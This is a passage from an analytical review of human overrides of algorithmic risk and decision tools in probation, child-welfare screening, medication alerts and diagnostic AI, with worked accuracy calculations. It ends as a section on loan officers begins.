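The sex-offence policy also accounts for much of the difference by race and gender. White people were 35 percent of those under federal supervision but 54 percent of those with overrides. Women were 18 percent of those under supervision and 11 percent of those with overrides. Of the people with sex-offence overrides, 68 percent were white and 2 percent were women. Among people with discretionary overrides, the share of women was about the same as in the whole supervised population, though white people were still overrepresented at 44 percent. Orton and colleagues also found that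 override use in Ontario varied by race, gender and offence. In Québec, staff overrode men's and women's scores at almost the same rate.

### What overrides do to prediction

In Ontario, the risk categories generally predicted reoffending less well after staff had adjusted them. Orton's master's thesis, *An Examination of the Professional Override in the Level of Service Inventory* (2014), used the same records and found that the drop in accuracy occurred among people convicted of violent and sexual offences. For people convicted of other offences, the adjusted and original categories predicted about equally well.

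Cohen and colleagues calculated the AUC for people with overrides, first using their original risk levels and then their adjusted ones. The outcome was any new arrest within two years, excluding arrests for breaking the rules of supervision.

| Type of federal override | People | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
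| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The fall from 0.67 to 0.56 is therefore a poor measure of officers' individual judgment. Discretionary overrides made prediction worse, but by much less than the sex-offence policy did.

The sex-offence figures show how moving a whole group up lowers the AUC. Before the overrides, 5,596 of these people were at the low level, 4,201 at low/moderate and 2,523 at moderate. Police rearrested 6.5, 16.2 and 25.0 percent of them respectively. Suppose we pick at random one person who was rearrested and one who was not. The rearrested person was at a higher level in 50.9 percent of such pairs, at the same level in 30.8 percent and at a lower level in the rest. The AUC counts a tie as half a success, so it is

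50.9% + (30.8% ÷ 2) = 66.3%, or 0.66.

After the overrides, 11,502 of the 12,321 people were at the high level. The two people in a random pair were now at the same level 88.8 percent of the time, and the rearrested person was at a higher level only 6.7 percent of the time. The AUC becomes

6.7% + (88.8% ÷ 2) = 51.1%, or 0.51.

The original risk levels separated a group with a 6.5 percent rearrest rate from a group with a 25 percent rate. The overrides erased nearly all of that difference, which made the adjusted levels almost the same as guessing.

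Studies of other tools also mostly find that risk scores predict less accurately after an override. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed people with overrides separately, the average AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it.

Among young people, Parent and colleagues found that overrides did not improve accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues found that the youth tool predicted reoffending well in their sample as a whole but no better than chance among youths with overrides. Their result is based on only about 136 young people. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) examined a different youth tool in Ohio and found that the original levels predicted better than the adjusted ones, but according to Cohen and colleagues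 the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the researchers had a stake in these tools. Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI, and Lowenkamp helped build the PCRA. Neither connection accounts for the result calculated above, which anyone can reproduce from the published counts.

### Were the people whom staff raised more dangerous than their scores?

To tell whether overrides improve a risk score, researchers have to compare people whose scores were overridden with people who had the same original score and no override. They cannot tell from an AUC calculated only among people with overrides, because it measures only ranking and would not change if officers raised everyone in that group by one level.

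Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, in which people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level. This suggests that officers had not found a more dangerous subgroup.

The 2020 data support the same conclusion. Cohen and colleagues matched people with overrides to people without them on score, age, sex, race and district. Among people whom officers moved out of the low level, 7.0 percent were rearrested, compared with a regression estimate of roughly 6 percent for matched people who stayed there. The corresponding rates were 18.7 and roughly 18 percent for the low/moderate level, and 27.9 and roughly 29 percent for the moderate level.

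About 22,000 people scored high on the PCRA, but these overrides raised the number under the closest supervision to about 39,000. Police rearrested 16.9 percent of the people officers had moved to that level, compared with roughly 40 percent of the matched people whose scores had put them there.

The rare downward overrides look better. Federal officers lowered 175 people to the low level, and police rearrested 9.7 percent of them. Rearrest rates at the higher levels were about 18 percent or more, so officers seem to have picked out people who were safer than their scores suggested. But that 9.7 percent rate is based on only about 17 arrests, and the parolees whom Georgia officers lowered did no better than those left at the recommended level.

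Guay and Parent also report that upward and downward overrides produced different results. Their sample had far more downward overrides than most samples, yet the AUC still fell among people with overrides when both directions were combined.

### Could closer supervision hide good judgment?

The best objection to all these findings is that closer supervision may prevent offences, as it seemed to in Georgia, and so make a sound override look like a mistake. Frechette and Lussier cite research in which people with upward overrides had more contact with their probation officers and more intensive treatment than others in their original risk category, so they did not try to judge whether the Québec overrides were right.

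The overall rearrest rate was 15.0 percent under both the original and the adjusted levels, because both figures count the same arrests of the same people. Cohen and colleagues reply to the objection by citing the equal rates as evidence that the overrides merely reshuffled people. This does not answer the objection, because the rates would be equal however effective the supervision was.

Nearly everyone in the sex-offence group went to the highest supervision level, yet the original score still separated people with low rearrest rates from people with much higher ones. Differences in supervision level can't explain this, because there were almost none. Putting nearly everyone at the top level therefore discarded useful information about who was riskier. The whole group might still have reoffended more under lighter supervision.

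The evidence is weaker for discretionary overrides. People with overrides had about the same rearrest rates as others with similar scores. Either officers picked people who were no riskier than their scores indicated and closer supervision made little difference, or they picked riskier people and supervision reduced their rearrests by about enough to offset the extra risk. The second explanation seems less likely because the two effects would have to cancel out at each of three risk levels, but the studies cannot rule it out.

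McCafferty cites research suggesting that when staff overestimate a young person's risk, the extra intervention may make that person more likely to offend than lighter treatment would. Staff raise low scores most often, so their overrides could be worse than the comparisons suggest.

### When staff worry about a particular crime

Most of these comparisons count any new offence, but an officer who raises the risk score of a man convicted of rape is probably worried about another rape. Frechette and Lussier suggest that officers make many overrides because a new crime would be serious, even when one is unlikely.

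*Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) provides figures for testing this idea. Of the people in its sample with convictions for sexual offences, 44.1 percent reoffended in some way, but only 3.7 percent committed a new sexual offence. Suppose close supervision prevented every new sexual offence. By the formula given earlier, closely supervising the whole group would be justified if a sexual offence is at least 26 times as bad as needlessly supervising one person closely. If supervision prevented only half of these offences, a sexual offence would have to be about 52 times as bad.

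Wormith and colleagues found that overrides made the LS/CMI less accurate, especially for people convicted of sexual offences, because staff raised their risk levels too far. The LS/CMI score predicted new sexual offences with an AUC of 0.74, so staff could supervise the higher scorers most closely instead of treating everyone alike. Still, raising the whole group is not obviously wrong, because many people would accept either figure.

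Orton's thesis contains one result in the staff's favour. Among people convicted of violent and sexual offences, the adjusted categories predicted new sexual offences slightly better than the original ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. Officers who could not change the level might instead score people to get the level they wanted, or might supervise low-risk people closely anyway. The federal courts made a narrower change after research showed that the PCRA does predict reoffending by people convicted of sex offences. Officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before assigning such a person a supervision level.

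## Do child-welfare screeners catch the tool's mistakes?

At the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer calculates a risk score from county records, and staff decide what to do with it. Probation officers, by contrast, usually fill in their risk scores themselves.

The hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. About four calls in five concern neglect, a parent's drug use or some other risk short of abuse, and the county may choose whether to investigate most of these. A call screener recommends screening the call in or out. If it is screened in, a caseworker investigates the family. A supervisor makes the final screening decision.

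Screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how it works. The screener takes the caller's account, checks the names against county records and runs the tool. The tool uses hundreds of recorded facts about the children and adults involved to produce a score from 1 to 20, which reflects the estimated chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. If a call concerns several children, the screener sees only the highest score. The caseworkers who investigate never see the score, so it can't influence their later decisions about the family.

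In the first version of the tool, the default was to investigate any call with a removal score of 18 or more, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The second version, introduced in November 2018, added a default not to investigate certain calls. Since October 2019, that default has applied when the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. The default to investigate still starts at 18, if at least one child is below about 16. Supervisors may override either default. All other calls have no default.

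### Override rates in both directions

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff concurred with 61 percent of automatic screen-ins from December 2016 to November 2018, which means they overrode about 39 percent. All of these overrides were permissive, because the only default was to investigate. Other estimates of the override rate for the tool's first version are lower. The score-error study described below implies 34 percent, and a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which the county cites, found about a quarter. The studies cover different months, and the score-error study leaves out families already under investigation.

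Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, report how often staff overrode each default from late October 2019 onwards. They count a child once for every report, so the same child can appear more than once. Staff screened out 18 percent of the 5,113 children with a default to investigate, and investigated 19 percent of the 1,741 children with a default not to. The two rates are almost equal, even though missing a danger can lead to a child's death and to blame for the staff. Federal probation officers, by contrast, almost never lowered anyone's level.

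The fall from 39 to 18 percent doesn't necessarily mean staff had come to trust the tool. The later figure counts children instead of calls and comes from a different version of the tool. It also includes families with an open case, who made up 15 percent of the children. From July 2019, the county required a full investigation of most new reports about such families. That rule lowers the apparent rate of permissive overrides and raises the rate of protective ones.

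But decisions did change. Before the county had any tool, staff investigated 51 percent of the children for whom the later version would have set the default to investigate. Afterwards, they investigated 82 percent of such children. Among children whose default would have been not to investigate, the share investigated fell from 31 to 19 percent.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also report what happened to these children over the next 180 days. "Services" in the table means the investigation led the county to open a case or link the report to an existing one.

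| Default | What staff did | Children | Services | New report | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigated | 4,185 | 50.7% | 39.6% | 9.3% |
| Investigate | Screened out (permissive override) | 928 | – | 36.4% | 2.8% |
| Do not investigate | Screened out | 1,402 | – | 17.3% | 0.3% |
| Do not investigate | Investigated (protective override) | 339 | 15.9% | 18.6% | 2.7% |

Children whom staff screened out against the default were less than a third as likely to be removed from their homes as children whom staff investigated in line with it. But removal usually follows an investigation, so it is a poor check on decisions to screen out.

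New reports depend less directly on what staff decided, and by this measure staff seem much less able to spot the tool's mistakes. Among children with the same default, those whose default staff overrode had about the same rate of new reports as the rest. The tool's ranking predicted new reports better. Among children whom staff screened out, a new report was twice as likely when the default was to investigate as when it was not. This measure is also flawed, because services may prevent new reports and a caseworker's visits may prompt them.

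The protective overrides led to services for 16 percent of the children. By the earlier formula, investigating this group was worthwhile if missing a child who needs services is more than 5.3 times as bad as a needless investigation. Many people would accept that ratio, since an investigation is a much milder restriction than jail. But the 16 percent may be too high, because it includes reports that staff linked to an already open case.

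### When the screen showed the wrong score

A fault in the tool gave researchers a better way to test staff's judgment. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes", so a family with a long record could appear to have none.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with corrected inputs so they could compare the score the screener saw on each call with the one the tool should have shown. They studied 11,802 calls, excluding those with no score, those that staff were legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, add that the wrong ones tended to be too low.

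Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. If they had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated both groups equally often. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among calls that should have had a default to investigate, staff investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or low, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

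Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. When the tool marked calls for investigation by default, they overrode 43 percent of the mistaken defaults, compared with 34 percent of all defaults, so most of the mistaken ones still led to an investigation. At lower displayed scores, staff treated calls with inflated scores much like calls with correct ones.

The investigation results support the staff's choices. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15 percent of the others. The investigators had not seen either score.

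Staff were able to correct for the fault because they heard the call and could open the county database, where the family's history was still correct. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered it if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. But showing those facts might also have made staff less likely to check the original records.

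The study therefore gives good evidence that people can compensate for a computing error when they have their own view of the inputs. It gives much weaker evidence that they can outperform a tool that works properly, because it measures mistakes against the tool's own corrected score, so a screener who always agreed with the corrected tool would get a perfect result.

The recalculation may also overstate how well the staff caught the tool's mistakes. Information about a family can change after the call, for example when staff identify a different adult as the person responsible for the harm. If an investigation uncovered such facts, they could raise the recalculated score, and the staff would seem to have spotted a risk that nobody could have seen at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably affected scores less than the false zeros did.

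### Experienced and newer screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could correct the scores only because they had learned the job without a tool. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with calls from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 calls before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, with junior screeners, who had started after it arrived and handled at least 300. A third group worked only temporarily or had handled fewer calls.

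Senior screeners were much more likely than junior screeners to recommend an investigation, even when the calls had the same displayed score and involved similar allegations, children and adults. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. Yet the researchers found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for wrong scores.

Junior screeners followed the score more closely, but this did not make them detectably worse at handling its errors, which is reassuring. It also suggests that senior screeners' extra departures from the score had little to do with spotting its errors. They may have had a lower threshold for investigating. But the junior screeners worked alongside colleagues who remembered the old way of working, and an office staffed entirely by people trained on the tool might do worse.

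### Does the tool or the staff's discretion narrow racial gaps?

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) credit the tool with narrowing gaps between Black and white children. They compared how these gaps changed in calls where staff used the tool and in calls where they did not. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk calls fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap in removal rates among investigated children fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

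Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues credit the staff in their 2022 paper, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The two claims can both be true because they use different baselines. Suppose the gap would be 10 points with the staff alone, 12 with the tool alone, and 5 with both. The tool would then narrow the gap by 5 points compared with the staff alone, and the staff would narrow it by 7 compared with the tool alone.

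The table shows how much more often staff investigated Black children than white children in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2023 evaluation, after adjustment for age, earlier reports and other recorded facts.

| Score group | Default | Gap before any tool (points) | Gap from October 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | Do not investigate | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Low | None | 6.9 | 6.0 |
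| Medium | None | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| High | None | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| High-risk protocol | Investigate | 7.1 | −0.7 |

The gap between Black and white children almost disappeared where the tool set a default, but remained at about five or six points where staff saw only a score. This suggests that the default did more than the score to narrow the gap, although only the change in the high-risk protocol group is too large to attribute to chance. Staff overrode the default to investigate about equally often for Black and white children, so their overrides did not widen the gap again in that group.

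Across all groups, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children with similar scores and histories fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points, a change that could be due to chance. The unadjusted gap doubled. Before the tool, staff investigated 49 percent of Black children and 42 percent of white children, and afterwards they investigated 57 and 43 percent. If the scores reflect need fairly, the adjusted gap is the better measure. But if Black families have longer records partly because officials watch them more closely, adjusting for the score hides some of the disparity. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince note that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group.

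Other studies of the county found smaller effects. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children in the tool's first 17 months. Cheng and Chouldechova found that Black and white children with the same score had different investigation rates, but that other facts about the calls, including whether the fault had affected the score, explained the difference.

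*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, an earlier study by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if another report followed within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose after the tool was introduced, but the improvement faded sooner for Black children. Decisions to screen out may have become slightly less accurate. Among the 11 screeners with enough calls to compare, decisions did not become noticeably more consistent.

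The later changes are hard to attribute to the tool, because the county changed other rules and the pandemic began in the middle of the second study. For example, the share of investigated children who received services fell by 8 percentage points after adjustment, but in March 2019 the county had stopped automatically opening a case when an investigation reached its sixtieth day. Removals after an investigation fell by a third, and they fell by the same proportion after allegations of abuse, which staff must investigate regardless of the tool's prediction.

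A randomised trial avoids these problems. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one in Larimer County, Colorado, to test the effect of showing call screeners a similar tool. According to the Allegheny review, which gives no margins of error, the tool cut the gap between Black and white children by 50 percent for investigations and by 56 percent for hospital stays due to injury.

*Better Together* (2025), a later paper on the trial, reports that the Larimer tool showed workers only a numerical prediction of removal. If a number alone halved the gap in investigations, a default may not be needed to narrow it. The trial supports the claim that workers with a tool produce smaller gaps than workers without one, but it does not test Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues' claim because it had no comparison with the tool acting alone.

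### Removal is not the same as danger

An override may be right even when the tool's prediction is accurate, because the tool predicts something other than what the screener has to decide. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public page by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The model predicts removal from home, which officials and a judge decide. A child can suffer serious harm without being removed, and officials have more occasions to consider removal when they watch a family closely.

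*Better Together* gives two examples where the right decision may not match the score. A child with no earlier contact with child welfare may get a low score, but the law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history will probably get a high score, but staff should not investigate if the present allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The Larimer tool does not take the present allegation into account, so workers must consider it themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about Allegheny, where screeners also have to consider recent investigations and available staff, and nobody expects them to follow every score.

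The county dropped one of the tool's predictions for a related reason. The first version also predicted whether the hotline would receive another call about the child, but a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a better stand-in for danger because it requires a judge's order, but it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Injuries that put a child in hospital would be a more independent test, because child-welfare staff don't decide who is admitted.

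The objection justifies only overrides based on something relevant to the child's present safety. Some clearly are. In interviews for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' review, screeners described using details of the allegation to work out what was happening in the family, then deciding whether to rely on the score. But the interviews also showed that screeners did not know which facts the tool used or how it weighed them, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. The county's override rates don't distinguish overrides based on a weak allegation from those based on distrust of an unexplained number.

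## How often do clinicians override medication warnings, and are they right?

When a clinician orders a drug on a hospital computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show a warning, called an alert. An allergy alert means the record lists a reaction to the drug or a related one. An interaction alert means the drug could cause harm when combined with another drug the patient takes. A duplicate alert means the patient already has an order for the same or a similar drug. A kidney alert means the patient's kidneys may be too weak for the drug or the dose.

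A clinician can obey an alert by cancelling the order, changing the dose or stopping the interacting drug. A clinician who prescribes the drug despite the warning, often with a single click, makes a permissive override. The override rate here is the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override. Clinicians make a protective override when they decide against a drug that the software would have accepted, but researchers can't count these decisions because they produce no order.

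### Override rates and reviewers' verdicts

From 2009 to 2011, clinicians at a group of outpatient practices placed about 2 million medication orders, which set off 157,483 alerts. The clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of the alerts. Reviewers read the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53 percent appropriate. At a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts for inpatients, and reviewers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate.

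*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues, found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent across 23 studies. Reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate. The lowest override rate, 46.2 percent, is for the inpatient study that itself reported 73.3 percent, perhaps because the review's figure covers more types of alert.

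The table adds three sets of alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The third set includes five types of alert in six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Patients and alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
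|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, all types | 52.6% | 53% |
| Primary care, interactions | 60% | 68% |
| Inpatients, allergy, interaction and duplicate | 73.3% | About 60% |
| Outpatients, kidney | 78.2% | 29% |
| Intensive care, five types | 88.5% | 82% |

The intensive-care clinicians overrode the most alerts, and reviewers agreed with them most often. The primary-care reviewers looked only at the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, but still found about two-thirds of their overrides appropriate.

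### What "appropriate" means

Typically, two reviewers, often pharmacists or doctors, read the patient's chart independently. They judge the override by criteria that a team of clinicians has drawn up for each type of alert from guidelines and published research. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), overriding an allergy alert was inappropriate if the patient had a true immune reaction on record, had not tolerated the drug since, and was not being treated to reduce the allergy. Overriding a kidney alert was inappropriate if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the clinician had not adjusted the dose. Overriding an interaction alert was inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm the alert warned about, however rare.

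Reviewers usually agree with each other. Poly and colleagues report agreement of 0.79 to 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This shows that reviewers apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong. The interaction criterion above sets the acceptable risk close to zero, whatever the benefit of the drugs. Reviewers using it judged all 15 interaction overrides they examined inappropriate. These cases were unusual because the clinicians had dismissed accurate warnings as inaccurate. In the larger intensive-care study, by contrast, reviewers judged 82 percent of interaction overrides appropriate.

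Reviewers also depend on the chart, so they would wrongly count an override as a mistake if the clinician had a good reason but never wrote it down.

### Careless clinicians or a poor rule?

A high override rate may reflect a poor rule rather than careless clinicians. To tell which, reviewers have to examine individual cases, separately for each type of alert. In the outpatient study, for example, clinicians overrode kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate, but reviewers agreed with very few of the kidney overrides and nearly all of the allergy ones. The figures below come from Poly and colleagues.

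| Alert | Setting | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 78.0% | 12% |
| Kidney | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 74.4% | 27% |
| Kidney | Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Allergy alerts are often wrong because the allergy records are wrong. In the Brigham intensive-care units, clinicians overrode 99 alerts about acetaminophen (paracetamol) for patients whose records listed it as an allergen. In all but 10 cases, the recorded allergy was to a product that combined acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, which may have caused the reaction. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* describes a patient whose severe reaction to seafood was recorded as an iodine allergy,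 which led the software to issue a warning about the heart drug amiodarone.

Outpatient kidney alerts are usually sound. In the study of 4,120 such alerts, reviewers accepted only 85 of 289 overrides. They accepted most of those 85 because the patient's kidney function had dipped briefly below the drug's threshold.

The two intensive-care rows for kidney alerts come from the same hospital. In 2015, it replaced its own software, whose alerts staff had refined for years, with a commercial system. Half of the kidney alerts that clinicians overrode under the new system concerned electrolytes such as potassium, which the old software had not flagged, and most of these warnings did not matter clinically. Clinicians overrode more kidney alerts than before, and reviewers agreed with their overrides far more often, largely because the alerts had got worse.

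By contrast, clinicians followed nearly all of the alerts about drugs risky for older patients, but reviewers disagreed with 18 of the 21 overrides they examined. An administrator who looked only at override rates would worry about the kidney alerts, which clinicians were mostly right to override, and overlook the alerts for older patients.

Other studies evaluate the alerts themselves. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 cases involving 20 frequently overridden alerts and found only 7.3 percent of the alerts clinically relevant. The researchers chose alerts they expected to be poor, so this figure does not describe alerts in general. They also found that many physicians who seemed to obey an alert later placed the same order again, so override rates based on computer logs can be too low.

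*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of cases. One pair of blood-thinning drugs caused nearly half of the alerts. The software also searched for interactions over too long a period and did not use relevant test results, which led to many false alarms.

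EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reports a study in which clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts recommending a dose change and all 5,095 recommending that they avoid a drug. The researchers judged 12.5 percent of the dose alerts and 29.6 percent of the avoid-drug alerts appropriate. Overriding every dose alert is therefore better than obeying every one unless ignoring a correct alert is more than seven times as bad as obeying a mistaken one. For the avoid-drug alerts, that threshold is 2.4 times. If clinicians could not tell good alerts from bad ones, then at the four-to-one ratio used earlier, they should have overridden the dose alerts and obeyed the avoid-drug alerts.

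### Harm after an override

The Brigham intensive-care study followed patients who received a drug despite a warning. From July 2016 to April 2017, clinicians overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts, and reviewers judged whether 2,448 of those overrides were appropriate. In the 1,636 cases where the patient received the drug, other reviewers, who did not know those judgments, checked the charts for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from the drug.

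In one study of intensive care patients, there were 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer on average. Poly and colleagues list four other studies that linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse events.

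The link does not prove that the inappropriate overrides caused the harm. The reviewers classed only four of the 56 events as definitely due to the drug. Many of the rest were heart tracings showing that the heart's electrical recovery time (the QT interval) had become dangerously long. The reviewers judged whether an override was appropriate partly by the patient's earlier QT reading, so patients who already had long QT intervals were more likely to have overrides judged inappropriate. These patients were also more likely to reach the danger level whatever drug they received. One such patient, whose reading was already above that level, had a cardiac arrest after an override and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the drug might have contributed.

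The rates also imply that about three-quarters of the adverse events followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate, because these overrides were far more common. The reviewers could still have been right. At a risk of 2.74 percent, obeying the alert is better only if an adverse event is more than about 35 times as bad as needlessly withholding the drug. At 16.5 percent, the ratio is about five. These ratios assume that withholding the drug would have prevented every event, so the true ones are higher. Many people would therefore accept the lower risk but not the higher one.

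### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many alerts may start to ignore them, including the important ones, which is called alert fatigue. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. In the outpatient kidney study, clinicians who had received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the rest overrode about 70 percent on average. Both patterns fit alert fatigue, but the allergy alerts may also have become less accurate, and clinicians who often prescribe a drug may know better when its warnings don't apply.

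The Brigham's change of software gives a better test. In outpatient care, drug interaction alerts that interrupted the clinician rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and the share that clinicians obeyed fell from 30.7 to 6.2 percent. This was partly because the new system flagged many unimportant interactions, but clinicians also became less likely to obey alerts about the same pairs of drugs. For example, the share they obeyed about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin fell from 31.7 to 17.9 percent.

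In March 2016, the hospital turned off the least serious interaction alerts, which halved the total. The share of alerts that clinicians obeyed then rose from 9.1 to 12.7 percent for the most serious alerts and from 6.9 to 9.2 percent for medium ones. These small increases suggest that the number of alerts was not the main problem.

Another medical centre had a similar result when it eliminated drug-drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that the share of orders triggering any medication alert fell from 25.6 to 16.0 percent. The share of alerts that clinicians followed rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent, so they still overrode more than nine in ten.

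The design of the new Brigham system may explain more of the drop than the number of alerts does. The old software showed an interaction alert as soon as the clinician chose the drug. The new one showed all the alerts together just before she signed the orders, and she could dismiss them all with one click. It also no longer blocked the most dangerous combinations outright or required a reason for overriding medium-level alerts. Because the hospital made these changes at once, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

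Removing low-value alerts can still protect patients, even if clinicians override most of the remaining ones. In a randomised trial of 9,887 patients, nine Dutch intensive-care units switched in random order to interaction alerts limited to drug combinations that researchers considered high-risk in that setting. After adjustment, patients received 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations (plausible range 5 to 18 percent). Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from introducing alerts rather than from removing poor ones. The trial measured what patients received, which is closer to the purpose of an alert than the override rate is.

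### Overriding diagnostic AI

AI systems that suggest diagnoses from medical images can be much more accurate than prescribing alerts. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees at a South Korean hospital to diagnose 100 images of the ear. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images again with the AI's suggestions. The main task was to decide whether each image showed one of two diseases or neither, and the AI alone was right on 95 of the 100.

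Clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's suggestion in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They accepted the suggestion in 395 of these and were right 95.9 percent of the time. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, or 31.7 percent. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior trainees in 14 of 30 and junior trainees in 8 of 48.

The published counts show that these overrides did more harm than good. The AI misread five images, so it was wrong in 65 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians accepted a wrong suggestion 16 times, which leaves at most 49 wrong suggestions among the 104 they rejected. The AI was therefore right in at least 55 of the rejected cases, and the clinicians were right in 33. Clinicians had some skill at choosing when to override, because the AI was wrong in at least a third of the suggestions they rejected and only 4 percent of those they accepted.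 But the AI was so accurate overall that this skill was not enough to make overriding it helpful on balance. All three groups did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

The test may have been unfair to the clinicians. Yi and colleagues had the same two specialists label both the training and test images, so the AI was trained to match the people whose answers counted as correct. They also excluded images on which the two specialists disagreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases where a clinician's judgment might help most. The clinicians saw only a still image and could not examine the patient.

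*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports a similar pattern for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of about 1,030 diagnoses, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the answer wrong. They got the answer right when the AI was wrong in about 5 percent, so there were about three harmful overrides for every helpful one.

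Clinicians can also fail to override an AI when they should. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested this by giving primary-care doctors and medical students invented AI advice on images of the eardrum. The advice was correct for 18 images and wrong for three. It raised their overall accuracy from 64 to 75 percent, but it also widened the gap in accuracy between the images with correct advice and those with wrong advice. But the three images were harder even without the advice, and they are too few to show how often clinicians would miss an AI's mistakes in practice.

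## Do loan officers' overrides make better loans?

Lenders can measure both kinds of mistake in money. A lender that refuses an applicant who would have repaid loses the profit on that loan, and one that lends to someone who defaults loses much of the money lent. This makes it easier to work out when an override pays than it is in bail or medicine, although repayment records exist only for people who got a loan.

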